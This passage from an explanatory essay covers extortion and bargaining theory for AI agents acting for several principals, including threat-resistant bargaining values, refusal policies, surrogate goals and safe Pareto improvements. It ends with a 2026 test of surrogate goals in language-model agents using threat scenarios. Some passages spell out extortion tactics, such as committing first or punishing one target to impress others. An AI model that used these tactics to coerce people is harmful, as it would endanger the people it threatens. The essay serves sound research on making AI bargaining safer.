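| Ten parts, each retaliating for itself | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Ten parts that all retaliate together | 1 | 10.5 | about 0.1 |
| Ten parts, each too small to retaliate | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Splitting helps a great deal if all ten parts respond to a threat against any one of them. It hurts if retaliation has a minimum cost, such as a lawyer's fee, that S as a whole could pay but a single part can't. The extortioner can then collect from each part in turn with little risk of retaliation.

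She could also write to all ten at once and promise to hold off only if every one pays 1 unit. All the parts share S's values, so each would lose 99 if she went ahead. A part that pays may be wasting its money, because a single refusal by another part brings on the harm. If each of the others will pay with probability q, paying is worthwhile when 99 × q⁹ is more than 1, so q must be above about 0.6. Ten parts that doubt the others will pay might therefore refuse a demand that S as a whole would have met. If she requires only nine payments, each part has a reason to hope that it will be the one that doesn't have to pay.

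A has little reason of its own to join in S's retaliation, but Baumann suggests that two potential targets might pledge to support each other against threats. A and S could keep separate budgets and sign such a pledge. The extortioner would then face retaliation from both but could collect only from S. A would have to share the losses from retaliating whenever deterrence failed, and might prefer to break its word.

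### Threats while the weights are still open

So far the extortioner has been an outsider and the weights have been settled. But A and S first have to bargain over the weights, and each might threaten the other to get better terms.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases involving threats. In his game, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes it, each player first chooses what to do if the talks fail. Those two choices set the disagreement point, and the players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point. With equal bargaining power, that solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Each player picks a threat for its effect on the settlement, even if it would hate to carry the threat out. Nash proved that when both players choose threats this way,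 his two-player game has exactly one disagreement point.

The calculation is easier when the players can pay each other money and value it equally, because they then split the gains from agreement in half. Suppose that A owns 90 units, S owns 10, and pooling them would raise the total to 120. If neither makes a threat, each keeps what it had and takes half of the extra 20, so A ends up with 100 and S with 20. Suppose instead that A has a device that would harm S by 30 at no cost to A, and threatens to use it if the talks fail. Failure would then leave A with 90 and S with −20. Agreement is worth 50 more than that, so each gains 25, and A ends up with 115 and S with 5.

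Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same answer by dividing the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players act as a team and split the highest possible total equally, which here gives each 60. In the competitive part, each player seeks the largest possible lead over the other, and the loser pays the winner half the difference. With the device, A can get 110 ahead of S, so S pays A 55. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that all the major theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash and Harsanyi, agree in the two-person case with money. In a working version of the article, they call the solution the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value.

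The device earned A 15 units, half the harm it could do, though A never used it. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that adopting the CoCo value as a rule for sharing gains encourages everybody to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. If your opponent would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid an option you don't care about, having that option is worth 500 dollars to you. If A's device takes 4 units to build, A should build it. If S could build a similar device against A, S should too, and the two devices would cancel out, leaving both principals 4 units worse off than if neither had built anything.

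But S probably can't match A, because S's fear is easy to exploit and A may have no fear like it. If A's device did a harm of 300, the CoCo value would give A 250 units and leave S at −130, although the whole pool contains only 120. That division can't be carried out because S can't pay. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) points out that the CoCo value effectively assumes that the players can make side payments.

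Diffractor traces the problem to one of the axioms behind the CoCo value, that having more options can never leave a player with less. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If somebody fits a wheel, the opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time. Similarly, it might be reasonable to pay the threatener, A, if A had no choice but to set off the device, but A has other options.

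One remedy is to change what happens when talks fail. Diffractor suggests a fallback in which each player does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, with the players splitting any gains over that fallback equally. If setting off the device leaves A even slightly worse off, it isn't part of such a fallback, and S gets its 20 units back. If A loses nothing by setting it off, it still could be. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the players may disagree about which to use. A commenter also objected that a player can choose to be the sort of agent that never backs down, so that the harmful fallback is what would really happen. Another thought the fallback should match what actually happens when bargaining fails, but nobody sees the results of conflicts that the players avoid.

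### The ROSE value

The same author later proposed replacing the CoCo value with the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction). One player moves first, and the other responds with whatever is best for itself. The first player can take everything beyond what the second would have got from that response. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when it moves first and when it moves second.

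Suppose that joining the pool gives A 100 and S 20 before any payments. If A moves first and joins, S's best response gives S 20, and A can take the other 100. If S moves first and joins, A's best response gives A 100, and S can take the other 20. Averaging the two cases gives A 100 and S 20. If A moves first and also sets off its device, the total falls from 120 to 90, and S's best response is worth −10 instead of 20. A can still take only the difference, which is 100, so A gains nothing from the device, even if it is a hundred times as powerful.

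That protection covers harm that falls on S whatever S does. The author concedes that it doesn't cover conditional threats, in which the harm depends on how the victim responds. Suppose A's device goes off unless S joins the pool and gives up all 20 of its units. S's best response is to give them up, so when A moves first it can take all 120. Nothing changes when S moves first. A's average rises to 110 and S's falls to 10.

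The gap is serious because "harm unless you pay" is what most people mean by a threat. Still, A gains only 10 units, and it would gain no more with a device that did 3,000 units of harm. How much A can get depends on how much S can hand over, not on how badly A can hurt S. The author calls the ROSE value "threat-resistant" rather than immune, and isn't certain it is the right solution.

The ROSE value can also leave a principal with nothing for a useful contribution. Suppose S knows something that would earn A 50 units, and S would lose nothing by telling A. The CoCo value gives each of them 25, because S can threaten to keep quiet. The ROSE value gives all 50 to A. A reader of the proposal made a similar complaint, using the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away. The baker would get about a cent for it. He could protect himself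 by agreeing on a price before baking, and S could likewise agree on its share of the pool before doing the research.

The first method for larger groups treated every group of players as one big player, but this failed in the case of a house whose residents live with a bomb. The bomb counts as a player that loses 1 if it doesn't explode, a loss that a dollar would make up for. The method gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would explode. Averaging over every possible order of the individual players solved this problem. A trust with many principals must also give each one at least as much as they could get by leaving, or they have no reason to stay. If the principals can't pay one another, there may be several ROSE solutions, and they would still have to bargain over which one to use.

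### Delegates who threaten one another

In a *moral parliament*, delegates represent different people or moral views and bargain over what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version in which a lottery picks a dictator if the delegates can't agree. According to a note in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg noticed that when harm takes fewer resources to produce than benefit, the lottery gives a great deal of power to any delegates who sincerely want what others most fear.

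Suppose that a lottery chooses the dictator. A has an 89 per cent chance of winning, S has 10 per cent and a spiteful delegate, M, has 1 per cent. S's utility would be 100 under its own rule, 0 under A's and −9,900 under M's, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 9,900 = −89. If M's 1 per cent went to A instead, S's expected utility would be 10. S would therefore give up its whole chance of winning in return for M's promise to leave it alone, since that would give it 0 instead of −89.

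M isn't an extortioner, because it would do the harm anyway. But a delegate who didn't care about S's suffering could imitate M by committing to a policy that is terrible for S if it won the lottery, then offering to drop the policy in exchange for concessions. The designer could prevent this by recording each delegate's favourite outcome before bargaining starts and using only those outcomes in the lottery. A delegate who falsely reported a terrible favourite would risk getting that outcome. This wouldn't protect S from M, whose favourite outcome really is terrible for S. Excluding M from the lottery would help, but someone would have to decide which delegates count as spiteful.

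S's delegate could also set a floor at the result of the lottery. But if M is in the lottery, the floor would be −89 rather than 10, and S would have to accept the drawbacks of floors in general.

Voting rules can allow similar extortion. Suppose the parliament decides by lottery in proportion to votes, so that a proposal with 99 per cent support has a 99 per cent chance of passing. If the proposal would save S from a loss of 9,900, a delegate with 1 per cent of the votes can raise S's expected loss by 99 by voting against it, and S would concede a lot to win that vote. Under majority rule, a hostile delegate with so few votes couldn't change the outcome, so S would have no reason to concede anything. But majority rule would also give S's own 10 per cent of the votes little influence.

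### Fair bargaining doesn't stop outsiders

Principals who have learned to resist each other's threats won't necessarily be hard for an outsider to extort. The ROSE value settles how A and S share the pool, and the barn owner isn't a party to their agreement.

Protecting S in the negotiations can even increase what an outsider can extort by threatening S, because it gives S's losses more weight in the agent's decisions. Suppose the principals' weights match their shares of the 120 units. Under the CoCo value, A's device leaves S with 5 units and a weight of about 0.04. Under the ROSE value, the device has no effect, and S has 20 units and a weight of about 0.17. If an outsider then threatens S with a harm of 99, a combined agent that maximises the weighted sum would pay up to 4.1 units in the first case and up to 16.5 in the second.

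The trustee could instead apply the ROSE calculation to the barn owner herself, treating her as the other player. For the original threat, the ceiling under the weighted sum is 9.9 units. If she moves first and commits to doing harm unless the agent pays, the agent's best response is to pay her the full 9.9. If the agent moves first and commits to paying nothing, her best response is to drop the threat, because carrying it out would cost her money. The average is about 5 units, half the ceiling, which still makes the threatening letter well worth sending. The agent would pay nothing only if it could always move first.

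## Decide when to refuse and who bears the cost

An agent can move first by deciding its answer before any threat exists. In the example with a pool of 100 units and weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for S, the agent would pay up to 20 units to spare S a harm of 200 that costs the extortioner 5 to inflict. If she can predict this, she demands 20, or slightly less, and gets it. If she expects a refusal, she has no reason to write, so the agent keeps its money and S comes to no harm. An agent that gives the best answer to each letter can therefore do worse than one with a *refusal policy*, a commitment, made before any threat, to refuse always or with a set probability.

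### Keeping to the policy

The commitment to refuse must hold even after a letter arrives, when paying looks better. *Updateless decision theory* gives one reason to keep it. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted before it learned of the threat. If its policy is to pay, it attracts a letter and loses 20. If its policy is to refuse, its expected loss is 20 multiplied by the chance that somebody carries out a threat anyway. Refusing is better unless that chance is 1, so the agent refuses even when it is sure that the letter is genuine.

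In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann contrasts this with causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects. A target who reasons causally gives in to any threat that is credible enough, but a threatener who reasons causally may be unable to commit to punishing refusal, in which case targets might safely ignore her. Baumann adds that updateless reasoning could restrain extortioners too. Someone who asks what she would have wanted before she knew which side she would be on might decide never to extort anybody, if she thinks others' decisions are closely enough linked to her own. This reasoning would restrain the barn owner only if she cared what she would have wanted before she knew that she had the barns and the trust had the money.

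A designer doesn't need to decide which decision theory is right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory* proposes the name "commitment theory" for updateless reasoning and its relatives, because they address a different question from causal decision theory. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, a critique of common claims about how advanced AI systems would bargain, makes the compatible point that a causal reasoner who sees a problem coming can commit in advance to the policy an updateless reasoner would follow.

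A combined agent also has a principal who will want to break the commitment. Once the letter arrives, S would rather lose 20 than 200 and will press for an exception, and the extortioner may count on this. A doesn't want an exception, so the policy is more credible if the agent can't pay without A's consent. Announcing the policy, as the US government does with its refusal to pay ransoms to terrorists, also helps because an agent that breaks a public promise loses credibility.

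The trust also needs to define which cases its policy of refusal covers. In the discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a reader asks about a boulder rolling towards a car. Any driver would swerve, so extortioners have a motive to look like boulders. Samin answers that a driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody sent to make drivers swerve. She also shouldn't swerve for a person who made himself as unstoppable as a boulder because he expected her to swerve. By this rule, the trust should refuse a farmer who signed an uncancellable contract for hens in the hope of a buyout, but may deal with one who signed it to sell eggs. The rule is sensible, but it requires the trustee to find out why the farmer signed.

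### When the extortioner commits first

The extortioner can use the same tactic. She might hire a contractor to fill the barns on a fixed date unless the money has arrived, and choose one whose reputation depends on ignoring later changes to the instructions. If the trustee learns of this before he commits himself, his best response is to pay.

Baumann considers two parties who can simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, would never make the threat. It is equally plausible that the threatener commits to carrying out the threat and the target, foreseeing that, gives in. Baumann finds no obvious solution, and isn't sure that better prediction favours either side. When prediction is unequal, the worse predictor may even have the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the other party sees and has to adapt to. A trust that publishes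 its minutes might gain this advantage over an extortioner who reads them before committing herself, but not over one who commits first.

DiGiovanni considers this the most important misconception on his list. A refusal policy deters only those who look at it and choose their best response to it. But the agent ignores other people's commitments for fear of exploitation, so it can't be confident that they will respond to its own. If two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are back in the game of chicken, choosing at the same time whether to swerve.

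In the example, the extortioner gains on average from committing blindly to her threat if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in five. The agent gains from committing to refuse if it has any doubt that she will carry out the threat. Both conditions can easily hold at once. Both sides then commit, and S suffers the full 200. This can happen even though both sides lose by it, because each may have thought the risk worth taking beforehand. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating the matter as settled.

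It is also hard to tell whether either side is committed. Baumann notes that an extortioner can show she is serious by carrying out part of a threat, for example by filling one barn, but not if she can execute the threat only in the distant future. Both sides want to seem immovable whatever they intend, so an announcement alone should count for little.

### Who else is watching

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* looks at what each side gains from its reputation. Suppose one extortioner has twenty targets. If one resists, she can carry out her threat against it to deter the other nineteen from resisting. She may even want one to resist, since punishing it could secure full payment from the rest.

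With these numbers, the threatener can profit from carrying out a threat against S even if it frightens the other targets only slightly. If it makes each of nineteen other targets just 2 percentage points more likely to pay her 20 units, she gains 7.6 units on average, and carrying out the threat costs her 5. A refusal policy then doesn't deter her at all, even if she is certain it will be followed. Armstrong's test for such cases is whether she would gain by threatening somebody she knows will refuse.

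The incentives reverse when many extortioners face a single target. They have no other victims to impress, while the target can discourage the others by refusing one. Armstrong compares this to a government that won't negotiate with terrorists. When there are many extortioners and many targets, the outcome is hard to predict, and an extortioner may attack for reasons unrelated to her victim.

This gives principals like S a reason to merge. While ten of them act separately, an extortioner can hurt one to frighten the rest. After they merge, she faces a single decision-maker, though other trusts with similar principals may still be watching.

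S bears most of the loss when the agent builds a reputation for refusal. One executed threat lowers the agent's weighted sum by 20, so refusing the first letter is worthwhile for the agent if it prevents even one later letter. But S loses 200 from one executed threat and only 100 if the agent pays five letters, which would empty the whole pool of 100 units. S would therefore rather see the pool emptied than have the agent establish its reputation by letting one threat be carried out.

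### Conceding some of the time

An agent can remove the profit from extortion without always refusing. Let x be the demand, c the extortioner's cost of carrying out the threat, and q the probability that the agent concedes. If she carries out every threat that fails, Baumann's r1 is x / c, and the break-even chance of 1 / (1 + r1) found earlier means that she loses money on average when

q < c / (x + c).

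With a demand of 20 and a cost of 5, the probability q that the agent pays must be below 5 / 25 = 0.2. The agent can pay more often when the demand is smaller.

| Demand | Chance of conceding must be below |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 99 per cent |
| 1 | 83 per cent |
| 5 | 50 per cent |
| 20 | 20 per cent |
| 100 | about 5 per cent |

Samin's post describes the published version of this idea and credits it to *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. If 5 dollars would be fair, a responder offered 4 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps 6 dollars if the responder accepts, so her expected payoff is slightly less than 5 dollars, and she would have done better to offer a fair split. The responder still gets 4 dollars most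 of the time.

Samin extends the method to a game of chicken. A fair arrangement gives each driver 2, while a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way and loses 100 if they crash. The other driver should give way 97 per cent of the time. The limit in both games is (f + c) / (x + c), where f is what the threatener would get without making a threat. An outsider such as the barn owner has no claim on the trust, so f is zero and the limit is the one derived above.

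The formula assumes that the extortioner knows q, cares only about her average gain and always carries out her threat after a refusal. If she bluffs half the time, her average cost after a refusal is 2.5, and q must be below one in nine to deter her. If carrying out threats also earns her something from other targets, the agent must subtract those earnings from c. Once they exceed c, no value of q deters her.

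The agent must also know the extortioner's costs. Suppose the trustee believes that c is 5, and so concedes 19 per cent of demands for 20 units. If the extortioner is the barn owner, whose cost is half a unit, she makes about 3.4 units per letter on average. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to concede. With partial knowledge, the agent should keep q low enough to be sure that threats are unprofitable.

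Readers of the post point out that a proposer can exploit the rule by making another offer after each rejection. An extortioner could likewise delay carrying out her threat and keep writing until a draw goes her way. If each letter has a 19 per cent chance of getting her paid, five letters give her a 65 per cent chance. The agent therefore has to draw once for each threat and keep to the result. But somebody may write again because the facts have changed, and one reader doubted that any rule could allow for this without being exploitable.

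Randomising is also hard to prove. An outsider who sees two concessions in ten letters can't tell whether q is 0.19 or 0.3, and a trustee under pressure from S might secretly draw again. Public draws would help if the principals could tolerate watching them. One reader wondered how anyone could follow such a policy openly without being accused of gambling with lives.

### What a refusal costs each principal

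Suppose that if an agent is known to concede, it always receives a demand for 20 units. Let e be the probability that somebody threatens S and carries out the threat even though the agent has a policy of always refusing. The threatener might do this because she hasn't heard of the policy, doesn't believe in it, had already committed herself to the threat, or wants to impress an audience.

| Policy | A's expected loss | S's expected loss | Weighted loss |
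| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always concede | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always refuse, e = 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Always refuse, e = 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Always refuse, e = 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Always refuse, e = 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Always refuse, e = 1 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

S prefers refusal only when 200e is less than 20, that is, when e is below 0.1. An agent that maximises the weighted sum prefers refusal whenever e is below 1, and A always prefers it. When e is between 0.1 and 1, the agent protects the pool by refusing, although S would prefer to concede.

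When both principals value the pool equally, the agent's threshold is S's threshold divided by S's weight, as long as the result is no more than 1. If the demand is 5 units, S prefers to refuse when e is below 0.025, and the agent prefers to refuse when e is below 0.25. Reducing S's weight made extortion less attractive in the earlier calculations, but it also makes the agent more willing to let S suffer for the policy.

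Conceding some of the time shifts a little of the burden from S to A. If a threat arrives despite a policy of conceding just under one time in five, S expects to lose about 164, compared with 200 under constant refusal, and A expects to lose about 4 instead of nothing. The weighted loss is 20 either way, so the agent has no reason to object. S would prefer this policy to constant concession as long as the chance of such a threat was below about 12 per cent. That is only slightly above the 10 per cent threshold for constant refusal, because the agent still refuses this demand four times out of five.

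### Would S still join?

S will compare staying in the group with leaving it. If S left with its own 10 units and always conceded, it could lose at most 10. If membership brings S other benefits worth g, S does better inside when 200e < 10 + g. With no other benefits, e must be below 0.05, and if e is 0.5, the other benefits must be worth more than 90. S will also want to know how e was estimated, because A has an incentive to quote a low figure.

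**Compensation.** A could pay S for accepting the policy. Suppose that both have money outside the pool and value each unit of it at 1. If e is 0.15, refusal leaves S worse off than concession by 10 on average and saves A 20, so a payment of 15 from A leaves both better off. If e is 0.5, S needs 80, but A still saves only 20. S's average loss is 200e − 20, so A's savings exceed it only when e is below 0.2. Above that, refusal still looks worthwhile in the weighted sum, but only because the sum counts A's losses nine times as heavily as S's.

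The payment has to be part of the original agreement. An agent with these weights would never choose to move money from A to S, since it values a unit at 0.9 in A's hands and 0.1 in S's. If the payment comes only after a threat is carried out, A may also try to avoid paying.

If S cares about suffering in general, spending on relief can compensate S more effectively than paying S money. Suppose each unit spent on rescuing other animals spares S a loss of 10. If the extortioner carried out the threat, the agent could offset the whole harm by spending 20 units on rescue. Each principal would then expect to lose 20e, so both would prefer refusal whenever e is below 1, and the extortioner would get nothing. If each unit spared S a loss of only 5, the rescue would take 40 units, and both would prefer refusal only when e was below one half. No amount of spending on rescuing others would compensate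 a principal who feared for her own safety.

**A larger weight elsewhere.** The group could give S more weight in decisions unrelated to threats. For example, a policy might raise S's utility by 120 and lower A's by 15. If S's weight is 0.1, the agent rejects the policy because the weighted gain of 12 is less than the weighted loss of 13.5. If S's weight is 0.2, the agent adopts it because the gain becomes 24 and the loss 12. If e is 0.5 and the group can count on an opportunity like this, S's gain of 120 outweighs the 80 it loses by the refusal policy, and A's loss of 15 is less than the 20 it saves. The extra weight must not apply to threats, because if the refusal policy failed and the agent went back to judging each letter separately, a weight of 0.2 would raise its ceiling from 20 to 40.

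**Spending on deterrence.** Suppose the agent can cut e from 0.5 to 0.05 by spending 8 units on investigators and lawyers. The cut is worth 9 in the weighted sum, so the agent pays for it. S then expects to lose 18 (8 from the pool and 10 from executions) and A loses 8, whereas each would lose 20 under constant concession. If the cut cost 12, the agent would decline it, though S would still gain 78.

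Baumann calls measures against extortion a public good. Most agents benefit from them because extortion destroys value overall, but each can leave the work to others. He expects the most vulnerable to contribute the most. S might therefore pay for investigators who also protect A and several neighbouring trusts.

A right to leave the agreement is valuable to S if extortioners carry out more threats than A predicted. But if S can leave at any moment, an extortioner can threaten S, and after the agent refuses, S can leave with its 10 units and hand them over. To prevent this, the agreement has to suspend the right while a threat is pending, which is when S would most want to use it. A right to leave after a year's notice would still let S escape a policy that had worked out badly.

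### Does refusing wrong S?

The debate so far rests on the assumption that S's losses can be weighed against A's savings. *Contractualism* is a moral theory that resists this kind of adding up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it requires us to treat people according to principles they could not reasonably reject.

In *What we owe to hypocrites*, Frick (2016) tests contractualism with the case of Jones, who has no friends or dependents. Jones comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you pay him 20 dollars. Contractualism seems to permit you to refuse, because Jones is creating the danger himself. Frick thinks refusing would be wrong, since you could prevent something terrible at a trivial cost. He concludes that contractualists also need the consequentialist idea that some outcomes are simply bad.

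Critics of Frick reply that refusing Jones is permissible, provided he is rational and not mentally ill. Everyone has a special responsibility for their own welfare, and it passes to others only when somebody faces real burdens or obstacles in looking after themselves. Jones can save his life by putting the pistol down. But you should pay if he has locked himself into a bomb belt that he can't disarm, even though he built it, and you should help him if he has already shot himself and is bleeding on your doorstep.

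The same critics consider a version in which Jones threatens to shoot a man called Smith instead. They think you should pay the 20 dollars in this case, because Smith can do nothing to protect himself. Like Smith, S didn't make the threat and can't call it off, so even this defence of refusing Jones doesn't justify the agent in ignoring S.

The cases differ, though. Twenty units is a fifth of the pool, whereas 20 dollars is trivial, and a known habit of paying would bring more threats against S. S may also have agreed to the policy. If it knew the risk and could have stayed out without losing much, it has accepted some responsibility for the result, but its agreement counts for much less if its only alternative was to face extortioners alone with 10 units.

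Frick has elsewhere defended a version of contractualism that judges principles by what each person can expect from them in advance. If A's and S's losses are on a comparable scale, S's complaint against refusal is 200e − 20, and A's complaint against concession is 20. S's complaint is stronger when e is above 0.2, which is also when A can no longer afford to compensate S. Other contractualists, including T. M. Scanlon, look at what actually happens to people. For them, a victim who loses 180 more than she would have under concession has a stronger complaint than somebody who loses 20, even if the threat was very unlikely to be carried out. They would probably reject any refusal policy that was sure to fail eventually.

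In the hens' case, it is less clear who has the complaint. Scanlon doesn't allow people to reject a principle merely because it leads to impersonally bad outcomes. The family members who dread animal suffering are not in the barns, so their objection may not count unless the hens have claims of their own or the members suffer personally. Frick's appeal to bad outcomes avoids this problem because it gives the trustee a reason to care about the hens regardless of who is entitled to complain.

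His appeal is strongest when the demand is tiny, and in such cases conceding some of the time removes much of the conflict. If Jones values his life at a million dollars and would certainly shoot, he loses on average by making the threat once the chance of refusal exceeds about one in 50,000, so you could pay him almost every time without making such threats worthwhile. If an extortioner demands 0.05 units and would lose 5 by harming S, the agent can concede 98 times in 100. If the demand is 20, the agent must refuse more than four times in five, and S has much more reason to ask what it will receive in return.

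## Redirect threats to a harmless target

A refusal policy doesn't protect S when somebody carries out a threat anyway. A *surrogate goal* is meant to make such threats harmless. The designer gives the agent an extra goal that none of its principals cares about, in the hope that extortioners will threaten that goal instead of S. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

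### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and Bob carries out this threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

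The combined agent could do something similar. In the example with a pool of 100 units, the agent would give up to 20 units to avert the extortioner's threat to S, and she would have to spend 5 to carry it out. The designer could make the agent also count 5 units spent on platinum as a loss of 20. The extortioner could then demand 20 units with either threat, but carrying out the platinum threat would hurt nobody.

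An agent with a surrogate goal may still give in to extortion. Baumann admits that the goal doesn't prevent the agent from losing resources this way, or stop a malicious extortioner from using them to grow more powerful. It removes only the harm done when threats fail, which worries him most.

He doubts that people could deliberately change their own goals in this way. He tentatively suggests that the nearest human example is the fury some people feel when others burn a flag or a holy book, since the flag or book could be a surrogate for the success of a country or religion. He thinks the method is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

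### What the surrogate has to be like

The surrogate shouldn't interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so Alice can normally ignore them. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which Alice minds a sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. But she then needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

The surrogate goal should also be separate from what she really cares about. If it were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both. Even with the sphere, Bob might raise the stakes by threatening to make it and kill her too. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal of preventing something that can get worse without limit. If a bigger sphere is worse, for example, Bob can raise the stakes by adding platinum.

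Bob must believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks the sphere is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before, and she will respond as before, so she is no worse off. But once she dreads the sphere, she has a reason to hide this, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and others might be able to check this by simulating the system.

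For a combined agent, the most important requirement is what Baumann calls *threatener-neutrality*. Threatening Alice should be exactly as attractive as before, so she should be as willing to concede to threats against the sphere as to threats against her life. If the change makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish her for it by targeting her life. If it makes them more profitable, she loses more resources. The balance is hard to keep because new mining technology could make platinum cheap, and different threateners face different costs. Instead of a fixed surrogate, Baumann suggests a rule that picks one to suit the circumstances.

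Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that the new goals are unstable. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has the same reason to protect that new goal with another surrogate, or to stop caring about the sphere. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats to make spheres as seriously as death threats.

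Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which carrying out the threat does some good. The trust could treat the rescue of hens as a terrible loss, but only when somebody threatens it. The barn owner would then threaten to rescue 200,000 hens unless the trust pays. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle, and a mistake in it could lead the trust to oppose real rescues.

### Safe Pareto improvements

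An exactly neutral surrogate leaves the extortioner no worse off. A concedes what it would have conceded anyway, and S escapes the suffering. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study such changes in general in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send an army to claim the desert, or raise an army only for defence and let the other country have it. Without an army, it can send its leader to claim the desert or make no claim. Having an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then claim the desert, there is a devastating war.

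The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will demand, but they can still improve the result by telling them to use only the options without an army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should play it the same way. If both would have sent armies, both now send their leaders, and nobody gets killed.

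A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as the original instructions would have. The parties don't need to estimate how the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that delegates never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries must make their instructions conditional on each other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed leader. In some games, though, only one party needs to change its delegate's instructions, as the trust would by adopting a surrogate.

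*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies this reasoning to any choice between games whose outcomes nobody can predict. Suppose you can either have two people play chicken or give them 5 dollars each. You can't say which is better for them without knowing how they would play. But sometimes you can be certain that one game's outcome will be better than another's without knowing either outcome.

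These improvements don't have to remove all the harm from conflict. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players choose between tokens that stand for their moves, after agreeing what each combination of tokens will lead to. In the paper's version of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. If both choose the token for driving on, a lottery makes them both drive on five times in twelve and both swerve otherwise, so each expects to lose only 2. The other outcomes improve or stay the same, partly because the drivers can pay each other. In randomly generated games, safe improvements were much more common with such payments than under earlier methods. If the players can also trade with outsiders who bet on the tokens, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

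### When the parties have reason to agree

All parties gain if they adopt the same safe improvement, but each might still do better by refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three worries in a research agenda on the subject. Parties may bargain more aggressively once failure does less harm, much as insured people may take less care. Parties that refuse the improvement may bargain harder against those that adopt it. Each party may also insist on a different improvement, which would create a new conflict.

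*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which agents avoid all three, using a method called renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original demands, but if these lead to conflict, it proposes a less damaging outcome and accepts that outcome if the other side has proposed the same one. In the Center's example, one AI system demands half of a future system's values, while another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight without the device. Under the paper's conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given the other side everything it demanded.

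Those conditions are demanding. The agents must commit at the same time, and each must be able to check how the other would have responded to different commitments. They must also not expect punishment from parties who refuse to take part. The Center considers it an open question how strong these assumptions are. It also wants to correct one of the paper's algorithms, which is open to exploitation because it offers a fallback unconditionally.

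The barn owner might worry that the trustee will refuse more often once a refusal can't hurt any hens. The Center suggests two standards she could hold him to. The first would require him to treat her as he would if she had ignored the surrogate and threatened the hens. The second would require him to treat her as he would if he had known in advance that she would ignore it. A trustee can meet the first standard and fail the second, for instance by adopting a tougher policy towards everybody because he expects most letters to be about platinum. The Center is unsure whether the second standard is necessary. If it is, the trust should adopt its surrogate before making any other commitments about threats, while it still has something to lose from them.

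Baumann also recommends putting the surrogate in place before committing to refuse threats. Extortioners may punish a target for making that commitment, and if the surrogate already exists, they may direct the punishment at it, here the platinum.

### Tests on language models

Most of this theory assumes that an agent can respond to two different threats in the same way. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the model's user, and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of money in the surrogate version. Each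 scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

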